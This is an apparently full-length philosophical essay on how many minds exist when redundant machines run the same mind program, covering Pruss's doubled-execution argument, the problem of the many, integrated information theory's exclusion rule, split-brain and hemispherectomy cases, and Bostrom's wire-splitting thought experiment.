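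One objection is that b** isn't really a box, because its two halves may be light years apart. Pruss replies that we could join each box to its twin with a thin silk thread that doesn't affect how either works. Each pair would then be a connected object, but threads between your brain and somebody else's surely wouldn't create another mind. Besides, the parts of an ordinary component might work together by radio.

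He gets more support from emulation, in which one computer imitates another's processor box by box. If the state of a box is a number from 0 to 7, the emulator needs three binary digits to record it, and it may keep each digit on a different memory chip or even move some of them to a hard disk and back. Functionalists would normally regard the emulator and the original processor as a perfect example of two systems with the same organisation, so they can't require a box to be in one place. Grush (2016) says in *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies* that philosophers of mind have not adequately investigated some questions, including whether several brains could implement a single mind.

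The example shows that scattered parts can make up a box, but not that b and b* do. The emulator must read all three digits to determine the box's state, whereas we could determine the pair's state from either twin alone, as long as the pair isn't broken.

Another objection is that A** is redundant, since A* would keep running if A were damaged, and perhaps we should count only systems without redundant parts. Pruss answers that the doubling doesn't make A** redundant. Damage to A would leave A* running but would end A**, because the twins would no longer be synchronized and A** is by definition a synchronized pair.

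That answer depends on the unanimity encoding. Under the majority encoding, ABC does have a spare part, as the table shows. Someone who refused to count redundant systems could then exclude ABC, but not under the unanimity encoding. Such a refusal is also hard to defend, because people can lose some nerve cells and continue to think.

Pruss takes more seriously the objection that A** is not one system, because nothing that happens in one half makes a functional difference to the other. Two shielded computers in the same room affect each other slightly, since each emits electromagnetic waves. But 0 and 1 each cover a range of voltages, so these effects never change a functional state. A and A* could be related in the same way, or affect each other even less.

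He replies that what matters functionally depends on which system we mean. The state of b makes no difference to A*, but it makes a great difference to A**, because if b had been in another state, b** would have broken and A** would have died.

This reply proves too much. We can define a system made up of execution A and a lamp on the engineer's desk, which holds x when A holds x and the lamp is on, and which is broken when the lamp is off. While the lamp stays on, this system has the same history as A, and the lamp matters to it by Pruss's test, because switching off the lamp would break the system. There would then be a mind consisting of A and the lamp and, by the same reasoning, another consisting of A and a radio, and a third consisting of all three.

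If this reasoning is good, seven is much too low. The count stops at seven only if every candidate must consist of whole executions, and a functionalist would need a reason for that restriction. One possible reason is that B runs the program and the lamp doesn't. But when the machines are independent, B's running the program does no more for A than the lamp does, so it isn't obvious why running it makes B a suitable part of a larger mind. The lamp is a serious problem for anyone defending the number seven, though Pruss could welcome it as a further absurdity.

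The last objection is that one mind cannot contain another. If being part of A** stopped A from being a mind, it would stop A* too, and there would be one mind where we expected two. The functionalist might instead say that A** is not a mind because it contains smaller ones. Pruss replies by imagining that someone replaces a tiny component of his brain with a homunculus, a miniature person who reliably does the component's simple job. The homunculus finds the job boring and spends the rest of its time exploring the brain. Functionalism implies that Pruss would still be thinking, so his mind would contain the homunculus's mind.

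The homunculus is a good counterexample to the claim that no mind ever contains another. But it has its own thoughts and supplies one small component of the larger mind, while A has all the thoughts that A** has and goes through every step of the process that produces them. A functionalist could accept that the homunculus is a mind inside another mind and still deny that a mind can contain a smaller one that already does all of the larger mind's thinking.

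### Tied channels and a man with explosives

Pruss suspects that many readers will still see A** as two systems, so he connects the two halves. A device outside A and A* ensures that matching input channels always carry the same signal, and another does the same for the outputs. If the two outputs would have differed, some third signal goes out instead. With these devices included, A** has one set of inputs and one set of outputs, and he thinks it is very hard for a functionalist to deny that A** is a single system.

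Yet it still seems to contain only two minds. Suppose that somebody links your eyes to mine so that each of us can see only what the other sees, and puts radio transmitters in the nerves to our muscles so that we always move in unison. We could live like this if our surroundings were almost identical, and there would still be two of us. Pruss supports this judgement with the principle that tying channels together does not change the number of consciousnesses if it never in fact alters a mind's inputs or outputs.

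The tied pair is almost the same as a system that votes on its final output. A, B and C receive inputs from the same sensors, and the voter ties their outputs. When they disagree, however, the voter passes on the majority's signal rather than a third signal. The redundant brain that mako yass described is arranged the same way.

If the principle is right, installing a voter doesn't change the number of minds while all three machines work. It neither merges three minds into one nor creates a mind for ABC if there wasn't one already. The principle no longer applies once B's output is "red" and the voter sends "green" to the body, because the voter has then changed the output.

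The broken state of A** may also seem artificial, since both halves can go on working when they disagree. Pruss points out that a broken machine need not look broken. For example, a computer might detect a hardware failure and print a warning to ignore everything it prints afterward. He also offers a version with a more visible breakdown, in which a man called Black watches both A and A* and will blow them up if any box differs from its twin. The boxes never differ, so Black never does anything. His name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to interfere with another person's choice but never has to.

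Engineers have built less violent versions of Black. EPFL's description of lockstep machines gives the 1ESS telephone switch as an example of a machine with two copies of each element. If the circuit that compares the copies shut both down whenever they disagreed, the pair would have an ordinary physical broken state, and the unanimity encoding would describe it naturally.

With Black present, there seem to be three minds: A's, A*'s and Black's. The functionalist apparently has to add a fourth, each of whose boxes consists of a box of A, its twin and Black. We might object that these boxes overlap, since Black is part of all of them. Pruss therefore replaces Black with a large crowd, in which each person has a detonator and watches one pair of boxes.

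Suppose one of the watchers falls asleep. Either the extra mind disappears because someone who would have done nothing anyway stopped watching, or it survives and we have to say how many watchers can fall asleep before it disappears. Pruss says it can't fade gradually, because it either thinks the same sophisticated thoughts as A or doesn't think at all. He raises a similar question about cutting the connections between doubled circuits one by one.

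Functionalists already believe that things which never happen can matter, which weakens Pruss's claim that the watchers shouldn't matter because they never intervene. They distinguish a working counter from a film of one by how the counter would have responded to inputs it never received. A functionalist can therefore say that Black changes the organisation of the system simply by being ready to act. It is still hard to believe that he creates a sophisticated mind this way, because all he contributes is a crude plan to press a button when two things don't match.

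### Random components

Pruss admits that his argument assumes deterministic parts. Suppose a box goes to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and its twin does the same independently. Both go to 0 a quarter of the time and both go to 1 another quarter. Otherwise they go to different states and the pair breaks. The pair doesn't have the same probabilities as a single box, so the composite isn't isomorphic to A. He had no way to repair this when he wrote the paper.

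With three machines, the majority encoding happens to give the right probability for a fair choice, because at least two of the three go to 0 half the time. It fails for other probabilities. For example, if each machine goes to 0 with probability 0.9, the majority does so with probability 0.972, by the formula for the reliability of a voting system.

To escape the argument this way, a functionalist would have to say that every possible conscious mind made of matter contains a random component. It wouldn't be enough for all actual minds to contain one, because Pruss could use a merely possible mind as his example. He also doubts that quantum randomness, presumably the source, could be essential for thought.

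The escape would help little in the voting case anyway. Voting only works if healthy machines give the same results, so if the program needed random numbers, an engineer would have to supply the same ones to A, B and C. The three machines would then make the same random choices, and every composite would have the same probabilities as a single execution.

### Mixing executions

So far, each candidate has used the same executions for all its components. If we drop this requirement, a candidate can use different executions for different components. The counter has two components, the low-bit circuit and the high-bit circuit, and a candidate might combine A's low-bit circuit with the high-bit circuits of B and C. Each component can come from any of the seven groups of executions, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 candidates. A program with k components has 7ᵏ candidates, or 282,475,249 when k = 10.

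Pruss does not make this extension either, but his point about emulators suggests a further one. The data for a single box may move from one place to another, so perhaps a candidate could use different executions at different times. The counter has two components and the table has five steps, so defining a candidate takes ten choices. With seven possible subsets for each choice, there are about 282 million candidates.

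Most of these candidates go through the right states but lack the right connections. If the three machines run separately, B's high-bit circuit reads B's low bit, not A's. A candidate made of A's low-bit circuit and B's high-bit circuit would go through the right numbers, but changing A's low bit would not have changed B's high bit. The definition of isomorphism requires the connections to correspond as well as the states, so this candidate doesn't qualify.

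For a mixed candidate to have the right connections, every execution that supplies its high bit must also supply its low bit. Each execution can therefore supply neither bit, only the low bit, or both, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. In 2³ = 8 of these, no execution supplies the high bit, which leaves 19 of the 49 candidates.

The groups can differ only because the counter's low bit never depends on its high bit. If every component of a program affected every other, directly or indirectly, each group would have to contain all the others, so they would all be the same group and the number of candidates would return to seven. A simulated brain presumably has a lot of this feedback. So the count is 7ᵏ if only histories matter, but seven is a better estimate if connections matter too, at least when the executions are separate. Votes between the components connect the circuits of different machines,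 which changes which mixtures qualify.

Merle (2018), in *Modelling of consciousness and interpretation of quantum mechanics*, finds exponentially many observers within a single mind. He models a mind as a set of N two-state elements in the brain's proteins, which he calls c-bits. Any subset of them also meets his conditions for being an observer, which gives 2ᴺ observers (one fewer without the empty subset), "a lot for one body". He accepts that these partial consciousnesses exist, but thinks that probably only the complete set has a working self-consciousness, because the others lack some of what they need to make decisions or maintain a network of knowledge about the world.

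Merle's reason for playing down the partial minds does not apply to the composites, because AB isn't missing anything that A has. But Merle also says that the c-bits of two people together form an observer with two self-consciousnesses, since changing one person's c-bits has no immediate effect on the other person. If we treat three separate executions the same way, ABC is a kind of observer but has no unified self of its own, and there are three selves.

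### One machine under several readings

We can also find extra candidates in a single machine by changing which physical states stand for which states of the program. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, below 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and in between otherwise. If we count only signals above 5 volts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate is an AND gate. If we count everything above 2.5 volts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both readings correctly describe what the gate would do with any inputs.

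Another gate in the paper is an AND gate on both readings. With 3 volts on each input, it computes "0 and 0 gives 0" on one reading and "1 and 1 gives 1" on the other. Shagrir argues that a computer built from such gates could run the same mind twice in different states. One mind might experience a wholly red ball while the other experiences a wholly blue one. An execution on this hardware would count as two candidates before we counted any composites.

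The philosopher David Chalmers holds that the right computational structure is sufficient for a mind, and he accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind. His example is a powerful computer that runs two complex AI programs at once. Shagrir is more worried by this result, because the additional minds would be deluded about their surroundings and unable to influence anything. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* he argues that the result also undermines the assumption that mental facts supervene on physical ones.

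Ordinary hardware can also be read in more than one way. If we add 1 to the label of every state of the counter, the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 becomes 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, which is still a correct run. Adding 2 or 3 also works, so there are four readings, including the normal one. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, proves a much more general result. If a computer keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier value, we can read the final state it reaches for one input as the final state for any other input to the same algorithm. The stored input and the clock prevent different runs from merging or crossing, so we can exchange the labels of two whole runs and every state will still lead to the next one according to the rule.

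Stoica concludes that either a computer with a mind has many contradictory minds at once or thinking is not computation. He chooses the second. He argues that if every reading of your brain were a mind, nearly all of those minds would have incoherent beliefs about the world, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence that your beliefs are reasonably consistent.

Stoica illustrates the theorem with a program that tests whether a list of numbers splits into two parts with equal sums. The program checks only one division, in which all the numbers go to the same side, and decoding keys then turn its output into the results for the other divisions. But each key contains the numbers from the list, and applying it adds them up for the new division, so the decoding does the calculation. Stoica considers a similar objection, that the key merely reverses the computation and repeats it for another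 input. He answers that he applies the key in a single step, but a single step can still contain the whole calculation.

Chalmers would reject most of these readings, because he requires parts of the program's state to correspond to parts of the machine. Two of the counter's four readings meet this requirement: the normal one and the one that adds 2, which only swaps the labels of the high bit. The other two fail because the label of the high bit would also depend on the low bit.

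Stoica objects that such a requirement would make universal computers impossible, since they can simulate machines whose parts are very different from their own. This seems exaggerated, because a computer can use several memory cells to represent one cell of another machine, so that the parts of the simulated machine correspond to groups of parts in the real one.

The requirement does not rule out Pruss's composites. Each component of AB is a component of A together with the matching component of B, and AB responds correctly to every input that both machines receive. Someone who adopts the requirement to exclude strange readings will still have seven candidates.

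### What a functionalist can give up

Pruss responds by rejecting functionalism, at least in its standard materialist form. He thinks one variety, Aristotelian functionalism, survives the argument because it could require each box to have a unified essence, which the combination of b and b* might lack. But an electronic component is an artefact and may lack an essence too, and a person would surely stay conscious if doctors replaced the brain's components one at a time. Pruss did not endorse the Aristotelian variety in 2004, but he treated that as a separate question.

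In *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, Koons and Pruss make a stronger case for it. They argue that we can't define functions by what would happen under various conditions, because something might be ready to interfere as soon as those conditions arose. In their view, only the kind of powers Aristotle described can explain what it is for a part to work normally.

Rejecting functionalism removes the argument that the composites are conscious, but it also removes the usual reason for thinking that A, B and C are. Pruss notes that the Aristotelian variety doesn't obviously imply that a computer could have a mind. Someone who takes this approach to avoid counting seven minds in the voting system may end up counting none.

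Functionalists can also accept the extra minds, which may be easier if a whole can share the experiences of its parts. Roelofs, in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, proposes that a whole shares an experience of one of its parts to the extent that the experience is sensitive to, controls and coordinates with what happens in the rest of the whole. On this view, AB might be conscious by sharing the experiences of A and B, without having a third experience. There could then be more than three subjects but only three tastes of coffee. But if the machines are independent, A's experience controls nothing in B, so AB would share very little of it. A more drastic option is to stop counting thinkers and say only that certain thoughts occur. Pruss replies that he will either exist tomorrow or not, whatever thoughts occur.

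The remaining option is to restrict what counts as a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a mental state of a particular type is the role it plays in the system it belongs to. That definition presupposes that we already know which things are systems, so a functionalist can add a rule about systems without contradiction. The rule might allow only one of several overlapping candidates to count, or it might require that a change in one part would alter the later states of the others in the way the program requires. Even people who accept seven minds need some restriction, because without one they would also have to count the mind made of A and the lamp.

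## Rules for choosing among overlapping minds

Anyone who wants to keep functionalism and count fewer than seven minds needs a rule for choosing among overlapping candidates. Philosophers have proposed several, because ordinary objects raise the same difficulty. A cloud is a mass of water droplets that thins out gradually, so many of the outer droplets are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. The core of the cloud plus any selection of these doubtful droplets looks and rains like a cloud. Without a rule for choosing among these collections, we have to count either millions of clouds or none.

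Peter Unger named this the "problem of the many" in 1980. Peter Geach published a similar puzzle the same year about a cat called Tibbles. Suppose Tibbles has 1,000 loose hairs. The cat with all its hairs and the 1,000 objects that each lack one hair seem equally good candidates for being a cat, so there seem to be 1,001 cats. If we count every combination of loose hairs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, just as three executions give seven when we count every group of one or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003), philosophers have not settled whether the solution should come from metaphysics, the philosophy of language or logic.

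Brains raise the same problem, and not only for functionalists. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, uses the example of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a central hub distributes it to many other parts of the brain. If we ignore any one neuron in this workspace, the rest is still a workspace, so one brain contains many overlapping workspaces. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger considers whether such overlapping brains might all redundantly produce a single self, or whether each might produce its own, in which case billions of people are thinking Unger's thoughts. These two possibilities are Unification and Duplication, applied to brains that share nearly all their parts.

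### Infinitely many minds in one brain

In *The problem of the many minds*, Monton and Goldberg (2006) derive an infinite number of minds without using overlapping candidates. Their premises are that mental properties supervene on properties of the brain, that the universe consists of particles that take up space, and that each particle consists of infinitely many points of "particle-stuff" that persist through time.

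They then imagine a world whose particles are single points that move just as the centres of our particles do. The points that correspond to your brain therefore play the same causal roles as your brain's particles. By functionalism, they have a mind like yours. If we choose one point inside each particle of your actual brain, the chosen points move almost exactly as the imaginary ones do, so they should have a mind too. We can make this choice infinitely many times without using any point twice, so your brain has infinitely many minds, all having the same experiences.

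One can deny each premise. A dualist who thinks minds can vary independently of brains will reject supervenience. Physics has not settled whether particles take up space, and Monton and Goldberg recommend denying that they do to anyone who wants to escape the conclusion. Particles might be points, or there might be only fields, although Monton and Goldberg suspect a similar problem would arise for fields. One could also say that a particle persists while its points do not, but they doubt this is coherent. Another option is to reject functionalism, which they treat as a background assumption. They regard the argument as a problem for functionalists to solve, not as a refutation of functionalism.

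The weakest step is probably the claim that the chosen points have the right causal relations. Particles deflect one another, but it isn't obvious that individual points do. Monton and Goldberg reply that a particle is indivisible, so if one of its points had moved differently, the whole particle would have moved differently, and the next particle would not have changed course. That makes each point a cause on some accounts of causation, but it also means that no set of points could do anything the other sets did not do. Like the sets of points, executions A and B have no parts in common, but B can malfunction while A keeps running, so the case for two minds is much stronger.

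### What the remedies give for three executions

One remedy is a maximality rule, which counts only the largest of several overlapping candidates. Sider describes many ordinary concepts as "maximal" in this sense. For example, a large part of a cloud is not another cloud, even if it would be one on its own. For the voting system, the rule keeps ABC and discards the other six candidates, leaving one mind.

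Geach's puzzle contains an argument against such rules. It assumes that whether something is a cloud doesn't depend on what else exists. A given collection of droplets would be a cloud if all the other droplets vanished, so it is already a cloud. The usual argument for three minds has the same form, since A would clearly have a mind if we switched off B and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the assumption. If more droplets gathered around a cloud, the original droplets would then be only part of a cloud, even though they hadn't changed.

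This rule works well for clouds, because it affects only what we call the droplets, but it is harder to accept for minds. If A is in agony, the rule implies that A stops being a subject of pain as soon as an engineer starts B and C, even though A continues through exactly the same states. Perhaps the pain now belongs to ABC, but it is unclear why starting B and C would change whose pain it is when they have no effect on A.

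The rule must also limit what the largest candidate can include. ABC together with the engineer's lamp is larger than ABC. So is ABC together with an exact duplicate on another planet, and if that combination counts, building the duplicate would end ABC's mind. We could require the parts to have some connection, such as a shared voter, but then that connection would mostly determine which candidate has a mind, with size mattering very little.

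Another difficulty arises if a fault makes B see a red lamp while A and C see a green one. The unanimity encoding then leaves A, B, C and AC as candidates. The largest that don't overlap are AC and B, so the number of minds rises from one to two. On the majority encoding, ABC is still a candidate and sees green. Since B is part of that larger mind, it has no mind of its own, and nobody sees red.

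Hilary Putnam proposed a rule with the opposite effect in 1967, in an early statement of functionalism. Under his rule, a system that can feel pain must not divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for feeling pain. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. AB, AC, BC and ABC all divide into parts that each run the program, so the rule excludes them and leaves three minds, A, B and C.

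The clause does little to solve the problem of clouds and cats. A brain divides into one neuron and everything else, but the neuron isn't conscious, so both the whole brain and the brain without that neuron remain candidates. The mind made of A and the lamp also remains a candidate, because the lamp isn't conscious. Under a stricter clause, no conscious system could have any conscious part. That would exclude A and the lamp, but it would also exclude your whole brain if your brain would still be conscious without one neuron, and it would exclude Pruss if he had a conscious homunculus in his head.

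Supervaluationists treat the problem as one of vague language. The word "cloud" can be made precise in many ways, and each acceptable way picks out exactly one of the overlapping collections. "There is one cloud" is therefore true on all of them, although no particular collection is definitely the cloud. David Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse.

Suppose that an acceptable way of making "mind" precise never counts two overlapping candidates among the executions, and leaves out no candidate that it could add without overlap. There are five such ways. One counts A, B and C as three minds, another counts only ABC, as one mind, and the other three each count a pair and the remaining execution as two minds. It is then definitely true that there are between one and three minds, but no single number is definitely right. The method works for the cloud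 because everyone agrees at the start that there is one cloud. There is no such agreement about the number of minds in the voting system.

Lewis also suggested that we normally count things as one when they are almost identical. Two versions of a brain that differ by a neuron are almost identical, so we count one brain. But A is only half of AB and a third of ABC, and even AB lacks a third of ABC. No two of the seven candidates are almost identical, so the count stays at seven. An example from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows why this is awkward. A mountain with two peaks might be two mountains, but nobody would count each peak and the whole as three. The voting system is like a mountain with three peaks, which the same method would count as seven mountains.

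Dan López de Sa develops a related proposal from a remark of Lewis's, which is to count only things that do not overlap. "There are exactly two" then means that there are two separate things of the relevant kind and every other thing of that kind overlaps at least one of them. As it stands, this gives more than one answer. A, B and C make "exactly three" true, AB and C make "exactly two" true, and ABC alone makes "exactly one" true. The same problem arises in Lewis's own example, a square with both diagonals drawn. The square contains four small triangles that do not overlap, but two of the large triangles also cover the whole square without overlapping.

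We can repair the definition by counting the largest number of candidates that do not overlap. This gives four triangles, three minds in the voting system, and one mind in a brain whose candidates all share most of their neurons. If Monton and Goldberg are right, it gives infinitely many minds, since their sets of points have nothing in common. C. S. Sutton's version, which appears in a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, ignores small overlaps, because seven townhouses are seven houses even if they share walls. Under this version, the voting system still has three minds if we treat the voter as part of all three executions.

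| Remedy | One brain with slightly different boundaries | A, B, C and their groups |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest candidate | 1 | 1 |
| Putnam's clause | many | 3 |
| Supervaluation | 1 | between 1 and 3 |
| Count almost identical things as one | 1 | 7 |
| Greatest number of separate candidates | 1 | 3 |
| Accept every candidate | many | 7 or more |

Most of these remedies correctly count one mind per brain, but they give different counts for the three executions. Philosophers designed them for candidates that differ by a single hair or droplet, which seem to be versions of the same thing. A and B share no parts, so neither can be a version of the other. At best, the remedies give us a reason not to count the composites in addition to A, B and C, and we would need a different argument to reduce those three to one.

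### Accepting all the candidates

The simplest response is to accept the overlap. Luke Roelofs takes this view well beyond seven minds. *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (2019) argues that a property can have a fuzzy boundary only if we can analyse it into degrees of something more basic. If consciousness is fundamental, as panpsychists believe, the boundary between conscious and non-conscious combinations of things cannot be fuzzy. Roelofs compares this to Lewis's argument that any things whatever make up a further thing, even the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey.

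Schwitzgebel (2021), in a review of *Combining Minds*, calls the result "elegant, promiscuous, and bizarre". On this view, every combination of things is a subject of experience, although most of these subjects are poorly integrated and cannot reflect on themselves. A together with the lamp is a subject, and so is half of A together with the moon. The number seven is special only if we count just the subjects made of whole executions.

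In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), Roelofs argues that overlapping minds are no more of a problem than overlapping physical objects. If we can accept millions of cloud-like objects in the sky, we can accept millions of minds in a head. The comparison is fair as long as the minds share their experiences, because the extra minds then add only more ways of grouping what is already there.

Mørch thinks minds cannot share experiences in this way. On her preferred view, a subject is just a bundle of experiences that are unified with one another and with nothing else. Suppose one subject tastes coffee, hears rain and feels warm, and a smaller subject has only the same taste and sound. The larger subject exists only if the taste and sound are unified with the warmth, but the smaller one exists only if they are unified with nothing else, so the two subjects cannot both exist.

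Roelofs would drop the requirement that a subject's experiences be unified with nothing else. Mørch notes that any selection from your present experience, such as your hunger together with one sound, would then be a subject. She admits that dismissing this result merely because it involves overlap would beg the question. But the result conflicts with the meaning of "conscious subject" in the counting problem, where the term refers to a whole bundle of experiences and not to any selection from it.

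Mørch's argument has less effect on Pruss's composites. He gives A** the same kind of thoughts as A, but he never says that they are A's own thoughts. If AB has its own taste of coffee, distinct from A's and B's, then the two machines share no experience with the composite and there is no contradiction. Someone who counts seven subjects can therefore answer her, but only by also counting seven tastes of coffee. That makes seven harder to believe, because the composites are no longer just different groupings of three experiences.

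### Integrated information and the exclusion rule

The best-known maximality rule in the science of consciousness comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory assigns each physical system a number, Φ (pronounced "phi"). Roughly, Φ is high when the system's present state carries a lot of information about its past and future states, and when this information depends on connections between the system's parts. To calculate Φ, we look for the way of cutting the system in two that loses the least of this information. If some cut loses none, Φ is zero.

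Almost any system whose parts affect each other has some Φ. Without a further rule, neurons, molecules, societies and galaxies would all be conscious. Tononi and his colleagues therefore added the exclusion postulate, under which "only one set can be conscious" among overlapping sets of elements, namely the set with the highest Φ. Size doesn't count in a set's favor, so adding a lamp to A doesn't make the larger set more likely to be the conscious one.

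Suppose machines A, B and C each execute the mind and send their outputs to a voter that sends nothing back. Separating A from B changes nothing, so under integrated information theory the combined system AB has a Φ of zero. The same is true of AC, BC and ABC. Including the voter doesn't change this, because Φ is above zero only if each part of a system both affects the rest and is affected by it. Only the single executions remain, so there are three conscious minds if each machine's circuits form one highly integrated system. They might not, because Φ depends on the physical wiring and not on the program. An ordinary computer could therefore contain many tiny conscious systems, or none that resembles the mind it simulates.

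If the voted result returns to all three machines, machine A can affect machine B through the voter. Integrated information theory measures such effects by changes in probability. If the other two votes are random, a 1 from A raises the chance that the voter passes on a 1 from one half to three quarters. The system as a whole then has some integrated information (Φ). If it has more Φ than a single machine, there is one mind; otherwise there are three. The theory doesn't allow four minds (the three machines and the whole) or seven (those four and the three pairs), because a whole and its parts are never conscious at the same time.

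The pairs cannot be conscious either. AB, AC and BC overlap, and they have the same Φ because the machines are identical. Mørch explains that, in the latest version of the theory, overlapping systems that tie are all excluded, and consciousness goes to the next highest. A, B and C also tie with one another, but the tie doesn't exclude them because they don't overlap.

The rule has the odd consequence that a small change in wiring can change the number of minds when the Φ values are close. Suppose that each machine has a Φ of 10 and that the whole system, with weak feedback, has 9.9. If the engineer adds one more wire and the whole rises to 10.1, one mind replaces three, although each machine still runs the same program and gives the same answers. With 1,001 machines, the same small change could replace 1,001 minds with one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects,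 the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, object to the theory because tiny differences in structure can make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of subjects.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, raises a more general concern about exclusion. Most materialists assume that beings with similar behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history do not differ radically in whether they are conscious. Exclusion abandons this principle to avoid minds within minds, which replaces one strange result with another. A defender could reply that many quantities in nature cross thresholds. But crossing a threshold usually comes with a change in what a system does, and the extra wire need not change anything the machines do while they agree.

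The support for exclusion is also weak. Its defenders argue that every experience has definite borders, with some things inside and others outside. Mørch, following Chalmers, answers that this shows only that a conscious system must have a definite border, and a part of the system could have one too. Defenders also appeal to simplicity, but once we accept a whole, its parts are not extra things. Simplicity does count against Pruss's composites if each has an additional experience.

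It is also unclear whether Φ measures the right thing. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson discusses a square grid of simple logic gates that does nothing intelligent. With n gates, its Φ is about √n, and Tononi accepts that a large enough grid would be conscious. If the gates are arranged in a line, Φ stays tiny however many there are, so under Tononi's theory the line is not conscious. Aaronson is more confident that his toaster isn't conscious than of any of Tononi's postulates. If we use Φ to count the minds in the voting system, two machines that do the same job could have different numbers of minds because their gates are arranged differently.

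### Left, right and whole

Human brains may contain minds within minds. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, bases his argument on two medical procedures. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the brain, usually to stop severe seizures. Some patients later finish college and hold regular jobs. In the Wada test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes while the patient does language and memory tasks with the other. Once it wakes, they repeat the test on the other side. The drug usually misses the area supplied by one of the three cerebral arteries, so the test only rarely anaesthetises an entire hemisphere.

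Patients are conscious when only one hemisphere is working, whichever one it is. Blackmon argues that each hemisphere must have been conscious all along. A patient who loses the right hemisphere experiences interacting with it before the operation and experiences its absence afterward. Whatever interacted with the right hemisphere and then lost it cannot have included it, so the experience belonged to the left hemisphere, or to some part of it, even before the operation. The same argument applies to the right hemisphere when the left is lost. Together with the mind of the whole brain, this makes at least three minds per person, and three is the number the subset count gives for two parts.

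Blackmon considers the objection that consciousness depends on some structure the hemispheres share, such as the brain stem. He replies that this would make the processing in the hemispheres unconscious, contrary to what neuroscientists believe, and that the brain stem has parts too, so the same argument could apply to it.

A more serious objection is that one subject could depend on the whole brain before losing a hemisphere and on the remaining half afterwards. When someone loses a leg, we don't conclude that a one-legged person was inside them beforehand. Blackmon says that by losing a hemisphere he means becoming detached from something separate, not losing a part. But the patient's experience would presumably be the same either way, so it cannot show that a separate mind existed in the left hemisphere before the operation.

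Blackmon could also argue from his assumption that a thing's experiences depend only on its intrinsic physical properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings. On that assumption, if the left hemisphere is conscious alone, it must also have been conscious whenever it was in exactly the same internal state with the right hemisphere attached. But it was probably never in that state while attached, because losing the right hemisphere cuts off an enormous number of signals. In the voting system, if the voter sends nothing back, switching off B and C leaves every state of A unchanged, so Blackmon's assumption supports a separate mind in A better than it supports one in either hemisphere.

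A believer in exclusion has to reject the assumption, because exclusion makes a system's consciousness depend on whether a larger system around it has more Φ. In the Wada test, this could mean that the left hemisphere gains a mind of its own when the right one is anesthetized and loses it when the anesthetic wears off a few minutes later. Putnam's clause has a different problem. If both hemispheres are conscious, it excludes the whole brain, whose mind we had least reason to doubt.

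*Split Brains and the Compositional Metaphysics of Consciousness* quotes Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1971 why this kind of reasoning shouldn't lead us to conclude that everybody has two minds, which usually "run in perfect parallel", and why we should stop at two. Blackmon goes further. People survive small strokes and the death of single neurons, so by his argument there is a mind in the brain without neuron 1, another in the brain without neuron 2, and so on into the billions. He takes this to show only that we don't know how much brain a mind requires. But it also raises the problem of the many again, and his argument offers no way to distinguish the two hemispheres from the billions of other candidates.

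Even if he is right about brains, it doesn't follow that the composites of A, B and C have minds. The hemispheres differ in what they do, especially in speech, and together they can do things that neither can do alone, which is some reason to credit the whole brain with a mind of its own. ABC, by contrast, has no thought or ability that A lacks, except the ability to survive a fault.

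## Causal independence and where the vote is taken

Another view is that two minds need two causally separate implementations, so that either could go wrong without affecting the other. Aaronson reports someone else's version of this view from quantum physics, where one computation can split into two that run in different branches of the universe's quantum state. On this version, there are two consciousnesses if the two computations never interact again.

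If the number of minds depends on causal separation, it also depends on where the vote is taken, because that determines whether B and C can override a fault in A while the program is still running.

### Splitting a wire

Bostrom bases his version of this view on a computer made of copper wires. It simulates a mind together with the mind's surroundings, so the program needs nothing from outside. He takes one wire through four steps:

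1. Electrical signals travel along the whole wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire, with no current passing across it.
3. An engineer inserts a thin sheet of insulating material where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

The same procedure works for logic gates and memory registers, so the engineer ends up with two complete computers running the program. Each half carries weaker signals, but signal strength does not affect the computation, and the engineer can restore it by adjusting the power supply.

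There is one stream of experience at step 1, and Duplication implies that there are two after step 4. Imagining a plane can't create a mind, so the second stream doesn't begin at step 2. Step 4 only moves apart two conductors that already work independently. Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins at step 3.

The insulator changes how the machine would respond to a disturbance, although it redirects no current, because none was crossing the plane. At step 2, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. The halves can't perform different computations, so the machine is still a single computer. After step 3, if matching parts of the two halves received different inputs, each half would compute with its own. The halves no longer have this counterfactual dependence on each other, and Bostrom thinks something like this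 kind of dependence is crucial to telling minds apart.

Bostrom's argument assumes that there was only one mind to begin with, which Blackmon's assumption about intrinsic properties puts in doubt. The upper half of the computer has the same copper and the same currents before and after the engineer inserts the insulator. If its experiences depend only on its own physical properties, and it has a mind after step 3, then it already had one at step 1. So did the lower half and many other slices, since we could have drawn the plane elsewhere. To avoid this conclusion, Bostrom has to say that whether a piece of matter has its own mind can depend on whether it is insulated from the matter next to it. This counts against his view, but otherwise a computer with thicker wires would contain more minds.

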